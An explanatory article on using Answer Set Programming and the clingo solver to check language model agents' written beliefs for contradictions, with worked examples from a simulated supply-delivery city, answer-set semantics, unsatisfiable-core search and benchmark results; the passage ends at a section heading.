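# Answer Set Programming as a check on the written beliefs of language model agents

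## What does it mean to check an agent's beliefs with a logic solver?

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until it reaches a goal or runs out of turns. Some designs make the model write a belief text before each action, stating what it takes to be true about its situation. A logic solver is a program that determines whether a set of statements in a formal language can all be true together. Checking an agent's beliefs means translating the belief text into the solver's language, adding the rules of the agent's world, and running the solver on the combined statements. If they can't all be true, the agent has contradicted itself or the rules, and the system can have it rewrite the belief text before acting.

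The formal language here is Answer Set Programming (ASP), a way of stating facts, rules and prohibitions so that a solver can compute every set of conclusions that fits them. The solver is the widely used clingo. Kostka and Chudziak (2026) ran the only direct trial of the method. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, they put such a check inside a team of agents that deliver supplies around a simulated city. Other arguments for or against the method have to come from logic and from experiments on related problems.

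### Why an agent would write its beliefs down

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025), a definition many programmers would now accept. The loop makes beliefs matter. An agent that carries food around a city may see the stock in its current district but have to remember or guess the stock everywhere else. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes a loop in which the agent needs a belief state because it cannot observe the true state of its environment. The agent updates this belief state on every pass and uses it to derive first a plan and then an action.

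On that account, an agent can have beliefs without writing them down. In the common ReAct design, the program appends every action and observation to a transcript, and the model picks its next action based on the whole transcript. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes such an agent as inferring its beliefs "latently". The agent never states these beliefs, so a solver has no written beliefs to check.

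Most designs that produce a belief text do so for reasons other than logic, such as saving memory. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) called the model twice per step. In the first call, the model updated its belief text using the previous text, the last action and the result. In the second, it chose an action using the task instructions and the new belief text, without the history. By the twentieth step, the belief texts averaged 21% to 52% of the length of the full history, depending on the model. People could read them, but they contained mistakes. Success rates fell in many settings, by as much as 58% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers often found the cause in the texts, where the model had dropped a fact, drawn a wrong conclusion or recorded a move that never happened, and then carried the error from step to step.

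A belief text can also help an agent when nothing checks it. Li, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models*, had teams of three agents search rooms and defuse bombs whose colour sequences they had to discover and remember. The agents kept only the last two rounds of history. Teams running on GPT-4 earned the full score with or without a belief text, but with one they needed 12.3 rounds on average instead of 28.3, and 86.1% of their actions were valid instead of 71.8%. Each condition had only three trials, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, if an agent improves when it writes down its beliefs and a solver checks them, the improvement may come from the writing rather than the check.

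In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the reason most relevant to this report for writing beliefs as text. They object to designs that leave the belief inside the network because this "lacks interpretability and limits external verification". A person or program outside the model can examine a sentence much more easily than a few thousand numbers. Their belief text is a set of separate short claims, each with a label on a scale from "confirmed" down to "unknown".

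### The text and the network's internal state

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute while producing each word. The belief text is an output of that computation, but it can differ from what the activations encode. Researchers estimate what the activations encode by training a probe, a small statistical model that predicts some fact about the situation (an opponent's card, say) from the activations alone. They then compare the probe's predictions with the language model's answers to direct questions.

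Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared probes of models' activations with the models' own answers in three kinds of game with hidden information, using open models from the Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families. The probes were more accurate on four of five hidden facts. The models' own answers were better on the fifth, a secret word, which the researchers attributed to the different method they had to use to read words from the activations. So a model can state something false while its activations carry better information. This doesn't establish that the model "really believes" that information, because information can be present in the activations without having much effect on what the model does.

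An agent can also state something correctly and still act against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that had to find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. It describes three failures in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose to move that way anyway. These examples do not show how often such failures happen. The reports came from separate queries, so the model could not see its own report when it chose a move. An agent that writes its beliefs before acting is more likely to use what it wrote, but it may still not do so.

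A solver tests only the beliefs as the agent wrote them. How much that limits the check depends on the agent's design. In ABBEL, the belief text is the agent's only record of the past when it chooses an action, so an error in the text affects the action more or less directly. In Kostka and Chudziak's system, the beliefs and the action are separate fields of one response, and clingo receives the beliefs.

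### Consistency and truth

The Open Logic Project's textbook chapter *Other logical notions* illustrates consistency with two sentences, "Jane's only brother is shorter than her" and "Jane's only brother is taller than her". Logic cannot show which of them is true, if either is, but it can show that they are not both true. The chapter calls sentences jointly possible if and only if there is a case in which they are all true. "Consistent" means the same thing here.

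If the second sentence is instead "Jane's only brother is younger than her", the pair is consistent, since a brother can be both shorter and younger. But both sentences are false if he is in fact taller and older than Jane. A consistent set of sentences may therefore be all true, all false, or a mix, while an inconsistent set must contain at least one false sentence, though logic alone doesn't show which.

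A solver can find contradictions in an agent's written beliefs, but it can miss a false belief that is consistent with the rest. If an agent writes that it is in district 2 and also that it is in district 4, the statements conflict and one must be dropped. If it writes that district 4 has 30 units of food when there is none, a solver with no other information about the stock can't detect the error. Lidayan and colleagues found a similar mistake in a code-breaking game, where a model wrongly assumed that the secret code could not contain the same character twice. That assumption can be consistent with everything else the model has written and still make it lose the game.

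Whether there is a case in which all the agent's statements are true depends on which cases one admits. "I am in district 1" and "after one move I will be in district 4" are compatible as English sentences but conflict in a city with no road between the two districts. The solver can detect that conflict only if somebody has given it the map. The check therefore always tests the agent's statements against a set of background rules, and a verdict of "consistent" means consistent given those rules. ASP also requires that the rules and facts support every conclusion in the set.

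### From air traffic control to language models

Researchers were giving programs explicit stores of beliefs long before language models existed. In the 1980s the philosopher Michael Bratman proposed a theory of practical reasoning based on belief, desire and intention. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) summarises these as the informational, motivational and deliberative sides of agency. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it wants, and intentions are what it has decided to do.

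In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) argued on engineering grounds that an agent needs beliefs. Their example was an air traffic management system that they were then testing at Sydney airport. The system gets wind readings from some aircraft, at some places and times, and no single reading shows the whole wind field. It therefore needs a component that holds its current picture of the world and that it updates after each observation. They called this component the system's beliefs and said it could be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions. They distinguished belief from knowledge because the component need only represent the likely state of the world and can be wrong.

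Their formal theory guarantees consistency because it models belief with the logic KD45, whose axiom D says that an agent never believes both a statement and its negation. This is a reasonable way to specify an ideal agent, and a programmer who controls what goes into the database can try to meet that specification. But nothing prevents a language model from contradicting itself when it writes its beliefs in English, so a designer who wants consistency has to test for it afterwards.

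Kostka and Chudziak, both at Warsaw University of Technology, arrived at that test in stages. *Synergizing Logical Reasoning, Knowledge Management and Collaboration in Multi-Agent LLM System* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2025), first presented in December 2024, describes SynergyMAS, a team of agents with business roles such as product manager and market analyst. SynergyMAS already used clingo to answer questions over a knowledge base. For example, if the base recorded that Alice had a task and that she completes every task she has, clingo could conclude that the task was complete. Each agent also opened its response with a section headed "My Beliefs", where it summed up its own position and guessed at what its colleagues were thinking, but the paper describes no logical check of that section.

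The system in *Towards Cognitive Synergy in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2025) kept the same division of work. Clingo again drew conclusions from stored knowledge, this time for one agent that combined the others' contributions. A "Critic Agent", another language model instructed to find fault, looked for inconsistencies between turns.

The 2026 study joined the two parts. Each agent's response could now contain up to four sections: "Internal Beliefs", "Beliefs on Others", a message to the team, and an action. The first is the belief text, which is private to the agent and covers what it has observed, what it expects the districts to need, and what it plans to do. A translation step turns this text into an ASP program. The solver, clingo, was previously used to answer the agents' questions, but now it checks this program for contradictions before the agent's reasoning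 can affect its action.

### The simulated city

The examples from here on come from the 2026 study, which simulates a city with four districts, d1 to d4. Roads connect d1 to d2 and d3, and connect each of those to d4, so the map is a ring and the trip from d1 to d4 takes two moves. Three agents start at the supply depot in d1, one carrying food, one medicine and one security, and each can carry only a limited load. On its turn, an agent either moves to a neighbouring district or hands over some of its load in the district it is in. The simulation reports illegal moves to the agent that attempts them. The agents take turns sharing messages through a shared memory, and their instructions are to rely on one another's messages for districts they cannot observe.

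Each district uses up 10 units of a resource per turn, and its stock cannot fall below zero. Health starts at 100. In any turn when the stock of a resource is below 10, the district loses 10 points of health. A stock of at least 10 but less than 20 costs it 5 points, and a stock of 20 or more costs nothing. The formula deals with one resource at a time and does not specify how shortages of two or three combine. Here is what happens to a district that starts with 30 units of food, has plenty of everything else, and receives no deliveries:

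| Turn | Food at start of turn | Health lost | Health after turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 85 |

After that, it loses 10 points every turn until food arrives. The team's score is the average health of d2, d3 and d4 at the end, after at most seven turns per agent.

These rules let a solver check specific beliefs. "I am in d1 and will reach d4 with my next move" contradicts the map. "Food in d2 is at 25, and d2 will lose health this turn for lack of food" contradicts the health rule. "Food in d2 is low" is harder to check, because the rules have thresholds at 10 and 20 and "low" does not specify which side of them the stock is on. Kostka and Chudziak report that in their runs the belief text, checked by clingo, prevented some logical errors, but that vague language limited its usefulness. They give no count for either.

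## How does Answer Set Programming decide whether beliefs are consistent?

An answer set is a set of conclusions that fits an ASP program and in which the program supports each conclusion. The beliefs are consistent if the program has at least one answer set. Unlike ordinary logic, ASP requires this support. An agent can therefore draw a conclusion because some information is missing and withdraw it when that information arrives. The requirement also leaves some programs without an answer set even though they are consistent in ordinary logic.

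### Facts, rules and constraints

The smallest unit is the atom, a simple statement such as `shortage(d3)`, "there is a shortage in district 3". An atom followed by a full stop is a fact. A rule has a head, then the symbol `:-`, which reads as "if", then a body of conditions separated by commas. Here is a short program about the simulated city:

```
district(d2).  district(d3).  district(d4).
supplied(D) :- district(D), not shortage(D).
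```

The top line contains three facts. The rule below it means that a district D is supplied unless there is reason to believe that D has a shortage.

The capital letter marks D as a variable. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (2008) treats a program with variables as shorthand for all the rules produced by replacing the variables with constants, so this rule stands for three rules, one for each district. A program without variables is called "ground".

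The condition `district(D)` is needed because nothing else limits what D can stand for. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) calls a variable safe if it occurs in at least one condition of the body that has no `not` in front of it. Clingo rejects a program with an unsafe variable before it looks for any answer set, so the rejection indicates that the program is badly written, but not whether the agent's beliefs conflict.

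A constraint is a rule with no head. It forbids a combination:

```
:- at(A,T), at(B,T+1), A != B, not road(A,B).
```

An agent cannot be at A at time T and at a different place B one step later if no road joins them. If the program lists the city's roads as facts and none joins d1 and d4, this constraint rules out the belief "I am in d1 and will reach d4 with my next move". A constraint can only eliminate sets of beliefs, not add beliefs to them.

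*Action-Centered Information Retrieval* (Balduccini and LeBlanc, 2019) explains a rule as a demand on a rational agent. If the agent believes the plain conditions in the body and has no reason to believe those marked `not`, it must believe the head. So an agent that believes d3 is a district, and has no reason to believe it has a shortage, must believe that d3 is supplied. Gelfond and Kahl's textbook adds a restriction, quoted in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (Lierler, 2024): "Believe nothing you are not forced to believe." An agent with the program above must not add the belief that d2 has plenty of medicine, even if it would be harmless, because nothing in the program leads to it.

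### No evidence for, or evidence against

The word `not` in these rules is default negation, so `not shortage(d3)` holds whenever the agent has no reason to believe there is a shortage in d3. `-shortage(d3)`, with a minus sign, means that there is definitely no shortage. *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added this explicit negation to the language. When a program has a single answer set, the answer to "Is there a shortage in d3?" is yes if the set contains `shortage(d3)`, no if it contains `-shortage(d3)`, and unknown if it contains neither.

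If an agent at the depot has heard nothing from d4, the rule above requires it to conclude that d4 is supplied. If the rule's last condition were `-shortage(D)` instead, the agent would conclude nothing about d4 until it had grounds to believe there was no shortage. Which version is better depends on how much the silence tells the agent. Silence is decent evidence if a colleague in d4 would have reported a problem, but worthless if nobody has been there. English rarely marks the difference between the two conditions. "There's no shortage in d4" can mean that the agent checked or only that it has heard of none, so whoever translates the sentence into a rule has to choose which meaning to use.

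When the available information is complete, anything one has no reason to believe can be treated as false. Gelfond and Lifschitz express this closed-world assumption with a rule of the form `-p :- not p`. The road map of the city is complete, so the constraint on movement can safely treat an unlisted road as nonexistent. The agent's information about stock in districts it can't see is incomplete, so it can't safely treat unlisted stock as absent.

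### Computing an answer set by hand

Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined answer sets in 1988, under the name of stable models. Their definition starts from a guess and tests whether the guess reproduces itself. For a ground program with default negation, the procedure is:

1. Pick a candidate set X of atoms, the things the agent might believe.
2. Delete every rule that has a condition `not c` where c is in X.
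3. In the rules that are left, delete all the `not` conditions. The result is the reduct of the program with respect to X.
4. Work out what follows from the reduct. X is an answer set if this is exactly X.

Gelfond and Lifschitz explained the deletions from the believer's point of view, in a passage that Lierler reprints. If I believe c, a rule that depends on `not c` is useless to me. If I don't believe c, the condition `not c` is met and I can ignore it. My beliefs are rational if they are exactly what follows from the simplified rules.

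The formal definition replaces "what follows" with the smallest model. A set satisfies a rule of the reduct if it contains the head or lacks at least one of the conditions, and it is a model if it satisfies every rule. X is an answer set if it is a model of its reduct and no smaller subset of X is. Since the reduct contains no `not`, it has exactly one smallest model, which can be built by applying the rules repeatedly, starting from the empty set. The lecture slides of Nebel, Wölfl and Lindner (2016) do this for a program with the fact b and the rules "a if b", "d if b", "c if d", "d if f" and "e if f". The first pass gives b, the second adds a and d, the third adds c, and the fourth adds nothing. The atom e is never added because it depends on f, which is neither a fact nor the head of any rule.

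Now take the supply rule for d3 alone. District 3 is a district in any case, so we can leave that condition out:

```
supplied(d3) :- not shortage(d3).
```

Only two atoms occur here, so there are four candidates. The table shows what follows from each candidate's reduct, before and after we add the fact `shortage(d3)` to the program.

| Candidate set | Follows without the report of a shortage | Follows with the report |
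|---|---|---|
| empty | supplied | supplied, shortage |
| supplied | supplied (match) | supplied, shortage |
| shortage | nothing | shortage (match) |
| supplied, shortage | nothing | shortage |

Without the report, the only set that reproduces itself contains `supplied(d3)`. An agent that started by believing in a shortage would fail the test, because nothing in the program supports that belief. When the report is added, the only answer set contains `shortage(d3)`. The conclusion that d3 is supplied disappears without anyone deleting it, because the rule that led to it no longer applies.

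In ordinary logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added, a property called monotonicity. ASP is nonmonotonic, so a new premise can invalidate an earlier conclusion. Kostka and Chudziak give this as a reason for choosing ASP, since agents can then change their beliefs when they learn new facts or resolve contradictions.

That reason applies to conclusions that rest on a default. In a typical example from Borroto and colleagues, John is carrying a football, walks around, picks up an apple and a baseball, and drops the football at step 6. By default, the program concludes that John still carries at the next step whatever he is carrying now, unless something ends it. Dropping the football cancels the default for the football only, so he still carries the apple and the baseball. An agent in the city could use the same kind of rule for things it saw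 a few turns ago and can't see now.

ASP never withdraws a fact. If a belief text states outright that d3 is supplied and also that it has a shortage, and the background rules forbid the combination, the solver finds no answer set. It does not determine which statement to drop, so the language model still has to resolve the contradiction.

### How a program ends up with no answer set

The simplest inconsistency is a broken constraint. Suppose the agent's text becomes the facts `at(d1,0)` and `at(d4,1)`. Because these are facts, every answer set must contain both. The constraint on movement rules out any set that contains both, so the program has no answer set.

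A program can also force the agent to hold a statement both true and false:

```
shortage(d3).  stocked(d3).
-shortage(D) :- stocked(D).
```

"There is no shortage in d3" follows from the rule and what the agent wrote about the stock, although the agent never wrote it down. Gelfond and Lifschitz pointed out that a simple preprocessor can eliminate explicit negation by treating `-shortage(d3)` as a new, unrelated atom and adding a constraint that it may not occur together with `shortage(d3)`. The contradiction is therefore another broken constraint, but one the programmer does not have to write. This check only works with the minus sign. If the translator renders "no shortage in d3" by leaving `shortage(d3)` out of the program, a report of a shortage will not conflict with anything.

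The single rule `p :- not p` is enough to make a program inconsistent. If we start from the empty set, the agent doesn't believe p, so the rule produces p, and the result doesn't match the set we started from. If we start from the set containing p, the rule no longer applies and nothing else supports p, so the result is the empty set, which doesn't match either. Programmers call this an odd loop because the path from p back to itself passes through an odd number of `not`s. In ordinary logic, "if not p, then p" is consistent and equivalent to asserting p. ASP rejects it because the rule supports p only when the agent doesn't believe p. The problem disappears if some other fact or rule supports p.

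One might think that no sensible agent would write such a thing. But consider "if d4 isn't going to get any food, I'll bring it some". This is a good plan. A careless translation that uses a single atom for d4 getting food produces

```
fed(d4) :- not fed(d4).
```

and clingo finds no answer set. The plan needs two atoms, one for food that the others bring and one for food that this agent brings. I know of no count of how often translators make this mistake, and the example comes from the logic, not from any experiment.

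Whether a program has an answer set depends partly on how the semantics was designed. *About epistemic negation and world views in Epistemic Logic Programs* (2019) uses a variant in which `p :- not p` has an empty answer set, on the grounds that a rational agent can make no judgement about p but may have other beliefs worth keeping. *Preferred Answer Sets for Ordered Logic Programs* considers a program with the facts a and b and the rule "a is false if b". It lets the fact a defeat the rule, and so accepts the set containing a and b. Such variants suit a system that must produce an answer from messy information, but in a consistency check they would hide conflicts that the designer wants to find.

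### Cycles that are not errors

Loops through `not` are harmless if the number of `not`s is even. Suppose the food agent believes that it will go to d4 unless the medical agent does, and that the medical agent will go unless it goes itself:

```
i_go(d4) :- not medic_goes(d4).
medic_goes(d4) :- not i_go(d4).
```

If we guess that only `i_go(d4)` is true, we remove the rule for the medical agent, the other rule becomes a fact, and exactly what we guessed follows. The same happens if we guess that only the medical agent goes, so the program has these two answer sets. Guessing that both go fails because we then remove both rules and neither atom follows. Guessing that neither goes fails because both rules become facts and both atoms follow.

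A cycle without any `not` is not an error either:

```
safe(d4) :- supplied(d4).
supplied(d4) :- safe(d4).
```

This program has one answer set, the empty set. The set with both atoms also satisfies the rules, but it isn't the smallest that does. *Refining Gelfond Rationality Principle* (2025) explains that to believe an atom, one needs a rule whose conditions one has already inferred from other rules. Here, each atom would have to be inferred before the other. When an agent reasons in a circle, the solver therefore reports no inconsistency, but it doesn't derive the conclusion. If the agent's belief text also asserts "d4 is safe" and the translation turns that into a fact, the fact counts as its own support and hides the circle. The support requirement restricts only what rules derive, so it gives no protection against an agent that simply asserts things.

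In the main study, Kostka and Chudziak write that clingo identifies logical inconsistencies, unsafe variables and "cyclic dependencies that may lead to loops". The first two are accurate, but the third is puzzling because clingo does not treat cycles as errors in general, and the two programs above would pass. The remark would fit Prolog, an older language that answers a question by working backwards through the rules and can go round a cycle forever. According to lecture slides by Eiter (2009), whether a Prolog program terminates can depend on the order of its rules, but termination under answer set semantics does not.

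For clingo itself, the remark could refer to odd loops, which do leave a program without an answer set unless something else supports the atom, or to rules that generate new constants without end, such as `turn(T+1) :- turn(T)`. Given a starting turn and no upper limit, clingo would keep producing turns and never start the search. Kostka and Chudziak do not distinguish these cases. If their system sent agents back to rewrite their beliefs because of harmless cycles, some of its corrections were unnecessary.

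### What several answer sets mean for a believer

Gelfond and Lifschitz originally described answer sets as "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold", and called a program well-behaved if it has exactly one. Later users of ASP dropped that preference. Lierler recounts that two papers in 1999 proposed using the language for search problems, with each answer set representing one solution. It is normal for such a program to have thousands of answer sets.

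If an agent's statements have two answer sets, they leave open a question that the agent could settle either way. The food agent above may believe that it is going to d4 or that the medical agent is, and its text does not determine which. The check still passes because it needs only one answer set. "Consistent" therefore means that there is at least one coherent way to hold these beliefs, though the agent may not have picked one yet.

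The consistency check only tests whether an answer set exists, but a designer can also use Clingo to find which conclusions hold in every answer set and which hold in at least one. Logicians call the first kind skeptical and the second credulous. "I am going to d4" is only credulous here because it holds in just one of the two answer sets, so acting on it would be risky. "Somebody is going to d4" holds in both, so the agent can rely on it as much as on its own premises.

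This kind of openness differs from ignorance. If an answer set contains neither `shortage(d4)` nor `-shortage(d4)`, the agent has no opinion. If one answer set contains `shortage(d4)` and another contains `-shortage(d4)`, the agent's premises lead it to take a side but don't determine which one. Both states can be reasonable.

### What the computation costs

A computer can quickly verify a proposed answer set by building the reduct and deriving what follows from it, but finding an answer set can be slow because each additional atom doubles the number of candidates. For ground programs with at most one atom in each head, called normal programs, deciding whether any answer set exists is NP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly, and no known method is fast in every case. In practice, solvers are far faster than a search through every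 candidate. When a partial guess fails, clingo records why and skips all other guesses that would fail for the same reason.

Before this search starts, a component called the grounder replaces the variables with constants. This can take more computation than the search itself. The constraint on movement has three variables, A, B and T. With four districts and seven moves, it has only 4 × 4 × 7 = 112 ground instances, but with a thousand of each it would have a billion. Grounders avoid much of this work by skipping instances whose conditions could never hold. If the belief text places the agent only in d1 at time 0 and in d4 at time 1, only one instance matters.

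Balduccini and LeBlanc used ASP to match questions with stories of up to 15 actions in a model of the Space Shuttle's reaction control system. Their program, which may run the solver many times per story, took 0.85 seconds on average when there was a match and 12.81 seconds when there was none and it had to try every option. A belief text about four districts is a much smaller problem, and calling a language model will probably take longer than running the solver.

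### Why the model should not judge the program itself

A simpler design would ask a language model, instead of a solver, whether the beliefs are consistent. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested how well 14 models handle the underlying logic in *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, using three tasks with 1,000 computer-generated programs each. In the easiest task, the model had to say whether an atom was true, false or unknown, given a program with a single answer set. In the verification task, it had to decide whether a candidate set was an answer set of a given program. Each wrong candidate was a correct set with one change, such as a missing fact or a flipped negation. In the computation task, the model had to produce an answer set, and any correct one counted. The programs in these last two tasks had about 15 rules and 14 facts on average, and the models saw them both as code and in stilted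 but precise English.

When asked to verify a proposed answer set, the models averaged 66% accuracy for programs with one answer set and 61% for programs with six, where guessing would give about 50%. They wrongly rejected 41% of the correct sets and accepted 39% of the sets that were missing a fact. Ren and colleagues conclude that models can judge whether parts of a set fit together but have trouble judging whether the set is complete.

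Models did far worse at computation, averaging 23.2% correct. On a separate collection built from 47 classic programs, including Sudoku and map colouring, the average was 8.6%, and the best model, o3-mini, scored 26.4%. Negation accounted for much of the difficulty. Models solved 56.1% of the computation problems that had neither kind of negation, and 19.4% of the rest. They also scored much lower on programs with cycles.

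The scores behind these averages vary widely. Models trained to reason at length did much better than the others, and o3-mini scored about 98% on the true, false or unknown task. DeepSeek R1 computed 81.7% of the answer sets correctly when given the programs as code, but only 29.7% when given the same material in English.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether models can recognise an inconsistent program, since every program in it has at least one answer set. Recognising that a program has no answer set should generally be harder than finding one, because it requires ruling out every candidate. But if an agent writes "I am in d2" and two lines later "I am in d4", a model could probably spot the contradiction easily. The results are a much stronger reason to distrust a model's verdict on programs with defaults and long chains of rules than on short, obvious contradictions.

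More recently, Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, compared five models working alone with the same models writing ASP programs for clingo to run. ASP can express defaults directly, which the more common SMT solvers cannot. With clingo, average accuracy rose from 59.0% to 90.5% on 200 problems that required skeptical conclusions, and from 52.9% to 81.0% on 200 that required credulous ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the five with clingo, went from 61.0% to 93.8% on the credulous problems. But on another benchmark, where the text itself states which rule takes priority in a conflict, average accuracy was 82.4% with clingo and 84.7% without it. Ishay and Lee think that models can learn a routine for such cases, but that a system that produces one word after another has difficulty keeping track of several possible sets of beliefs at once.

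The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones reason much better, and may well be reliable on programs as small as those about the city. Even so, a solver has advantages that don't depend on the models being weak. Clingo's result follows from the definition of an answer set, and is the same every time it runs on the same program. Another program can also use clingo to isolate the statements that conflict, which gives the agent something specific to correct. But clingo can't detect or fix a poor translation of a good plan, such as the line `fed(d4) :- not fed(d4)`, which a language model wrote.

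## How is a belief text translated, checked and sent back?

When clingo finds no answer set for an agent's translated beliefs, Kostka and Chudziak's system searches for a minimal group of conflicting statements. A language model explains the conflict in English, and the agent rewrites its beliefs, for up to three attempts. The search is delicate because removing a statement from an ASP program can resolve a conflict but can also create one.

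### From sentences to a program

At the start of each round, the simulation reports the districts' health, the available resources and the agent's own load. The agent then writes its belief text in a form meant for logical inference. The text also draws on the agent's guesses about the other agents, from the section "Beliefs on Others", so a wrong guess can end up among the beliefs.

The translation step, presumably another call to a language model, produces facts about locations, loads and districts, and rules that relate them. Clingo checks these facts and rules together with preset constraints and the agent's existing knowledge base.

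The following example is an illustration, not a case from the study. Suppose the food agent writes: "I am in d2 with 30 units of food. I will move to d3 this turn." No road joins these two districts. In the program, a line that starts with `%` is a comment:

```
% background: the map
road(d1,d2).  road(d1,d3).  road(d2,d4).  road(d3,d4).
road(B,A) :- road(A,B).

% background: a move needs a road
:- at(A,T), moves(B,T), not road(A,B).

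% translated from the belief text
at(d2,0).
carries(food,30,0).
moves(d3,0).
```

The rule under the map makes every road usable in both directions. The facts `at(d2,0)` and `moves(d3,0)` together break the constraint, so clingo reports that the program is unsatisfiable, meaning it has no answer set.

That verdict applies to the whole program. The agent could easily find the mistake in a text of two sentences, but in a text of twenty it might change the wrong one, so the system has to work out which statements led to the verdict.

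### Finding the statements that conflict

An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the beliefs that cannot all hold under the constraints. It is minimal if dropping any one belief ends the conflict. Here the minimal core consists of the agent's location and its planned move, and excludes the 30 units of food.

To find the core, the system has to test different subsets of the beliefs. In the usual method, a choice rule replaces the three facts:

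```
{ at(d2,0); carries(food,30,0); moves(d3,0) }.
```

The braces mean that an answer set may contain any, all or none of these atoms, and the rule supports those it does contain. The system then passes some of the atoms to clingo as assumptions, which an answer set must contain for that run only. The choice rule is still needed because an assumption, like a constraint, can eliminate answer sets but can't support atoms. Without the choice rule, no rule would derive `at(d2,0)`, so every run that assumed it would fail.

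Kostka and Chudziak find the core with "a binary search approach across the assumptions set" and give no further detail. A standard version starts by putting the beliefs in a list and finding the shortest stretch, counted from the top, that conflicts. The last belief in that stretch must belong to the conflict, because the stretch was consistent without it. The search keeps this belief, discards everything below it, and repeats the procedure on the beliefs above it, now with the kept belief always among the assumptions. It stops when the kept beliefs conflict by themselves. If the list runs location, load, plan, the solver runs are:

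| Assumed beliefs | Is there an answer set? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| location, load, plan | no | look for a core |
| location, load | yes | keep the plan |
| plan | yes | the plan needs a partner |
| plan, location | no | keep the location and stop |

Binary search halves the list at each step instead of extending the tested part by one belief at a time. With 1,000 beliefs and a conflict between two of them, removing beliefs one by one would take 1,000 solver runs, while binary search takes a little over 20. For a belief text of a dozen statements, the difference hardly matters.

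Clingo does part of this work itself. *Cautious reasoning in ASP via minimal models and unsatisfiable cores* (2018) explains that when no answer set satisfies the assumptions, a modern solver returns a subset of them that is enough to cause the failure. Potassco's *clingo.solve* documentation describes a function that returns this subset without guaranteeing that it is minimal. The subset could also include the 30 units of food, so a further search has to shrink it.

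Ready-made tools can do this. The command-line tool described in clingexplaid's *Tools to aid the development of explanation systems using clingo* converts a program's facts into choices and assumptions and computes minimal cores. Its example has the facts `a(1)` to `a(5)` and `b(5)` to `b(10)`, and a constraint that no number may have both properties. The tool picks out `a(5)` and `b(5)` from these eleven facts.

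Users of clingexplaid can also limit which facts become assumptions. A core can contain only assumptions, and everything else is treated as true. If the agent's knowledge base already recorded `at(d2,0)` as a plain fact, the core in the example would shrink to just the planned move. That would be better if the location came from the simulation, since the agent can change its plan but not where it is. But if the knowledge base was out of date, the search would wrongly identify a good plan as the problem.

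Rules from the belief text need similar treatment. Janota and Marques-Silva (2014), in *On Minimal Corrections in ASP*, add an extra atom to a rule's conditions that acts as a switch. Applied to the faulty translation of "if d4 isn't going to get any food, I'll bring it some", this gives

```
{ use(r1) }.
fed(d4) :- not fed(d4), use(r1).
```

When the solver assumes `use(r1)`, the rule is active and there is no answer set, so the core correctly consists of this one rule. Without the switch, the rule would count as background and the core would be empty. The agent would then learn that something was wrong, but not which of its statements caused it.

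### Why deleting facts is unsafe

It might seem simpler to leave the beliefs as facts, delete some and run clingo again. In ordinary logic this works, because a consistent set of statements stays consistent when one removes some of them. ASP gives no such guarantee. Brewka, Thimm and Ulbricht (2017), in *Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, give a program of two lines:

```
a :- not a, not b.
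b.
```

It has one answer set, which contains only b. If we delete the fact b, the remaining rule becomes an odd loop and the program has no answer set.

The same thing can happen to an agent's beliefs. Suppose the background in the city example also requires somebody to be on the way to d4:

```
covered(d4) :- going(medic,d4).
:- not covered(d4).
```

Suppose the agent adds to its text that the medical agent is going to d4, which becomes the fact `going(medic,d4)`. The real conflict is still between the food agent's location and its plan. A search deletes one fact at a time and leaves it out if the program remains inconsistent. It first deletes the belief about the medical agent, and the program remains inconsistent because of the impossible move. But now nobody covers d4, which also makes the program inconsistent. The program therefore remains inconsistent when the search deletes the location,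 the plan and the load. The search ends with an empty core, which wrongly suggests that the agent's statements had nothing to do with the conflict.

Free choices prevent this. When the search stops assuming `going(medic,d4)`, the solver can still include that atom to satisfy the requirement about d4. Only the location and the plan are then needed for the conflict.

The program with the choice rule has a fixed collection of answer sets, and each assumption eliminates those that lack a certain atom. If no answer set contains both the location and the plan, none can contain the location, the plan and the load. Adding assumptions can therefore never end a conflict, and binary search relies on this property. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, build it into their definition of a core. They make each atom under test a free choice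 with two rules, "o if not no" and "no if not o", where "no" is a new atom meaning that o is left out. These rules form the same harmless even loop as the example of the two agents who each go to d4 unless the other does. They then add a constraint for every atom that must be true. A subset is unsatisfiable if the resulting program has no answer set, and minimal if no proper subset of it is unsatisfiable.

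Brewka and colleagues reach the same idea in a different way. They call a subset of a knowledge base strongly inconsistent if it is inconsistent and stays so whatever else one adds from that knowledge base. In their two-line program, the rule for a is inconsistent on its own but not strongly inconsistent, because adding b repairs it. Janota and Marques-Silva show that a single solver run can check every possible addition, with the subset stated as facts and all the other atoms as free choices. For normal logic programs, identifying a minimal strongly inconsistent subset is no harder in the worst case than the corresponding problem in ordinary propositional logic.

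Kostka and Chudziak do not say how they declare the beliefs to clingo. Their word "assumptions" suggests that they used the sound method. If they deleted facts instead, some of their agents may have received explanations that described the wrong conflict or no conflict at all.

### Minimal and smallest cores

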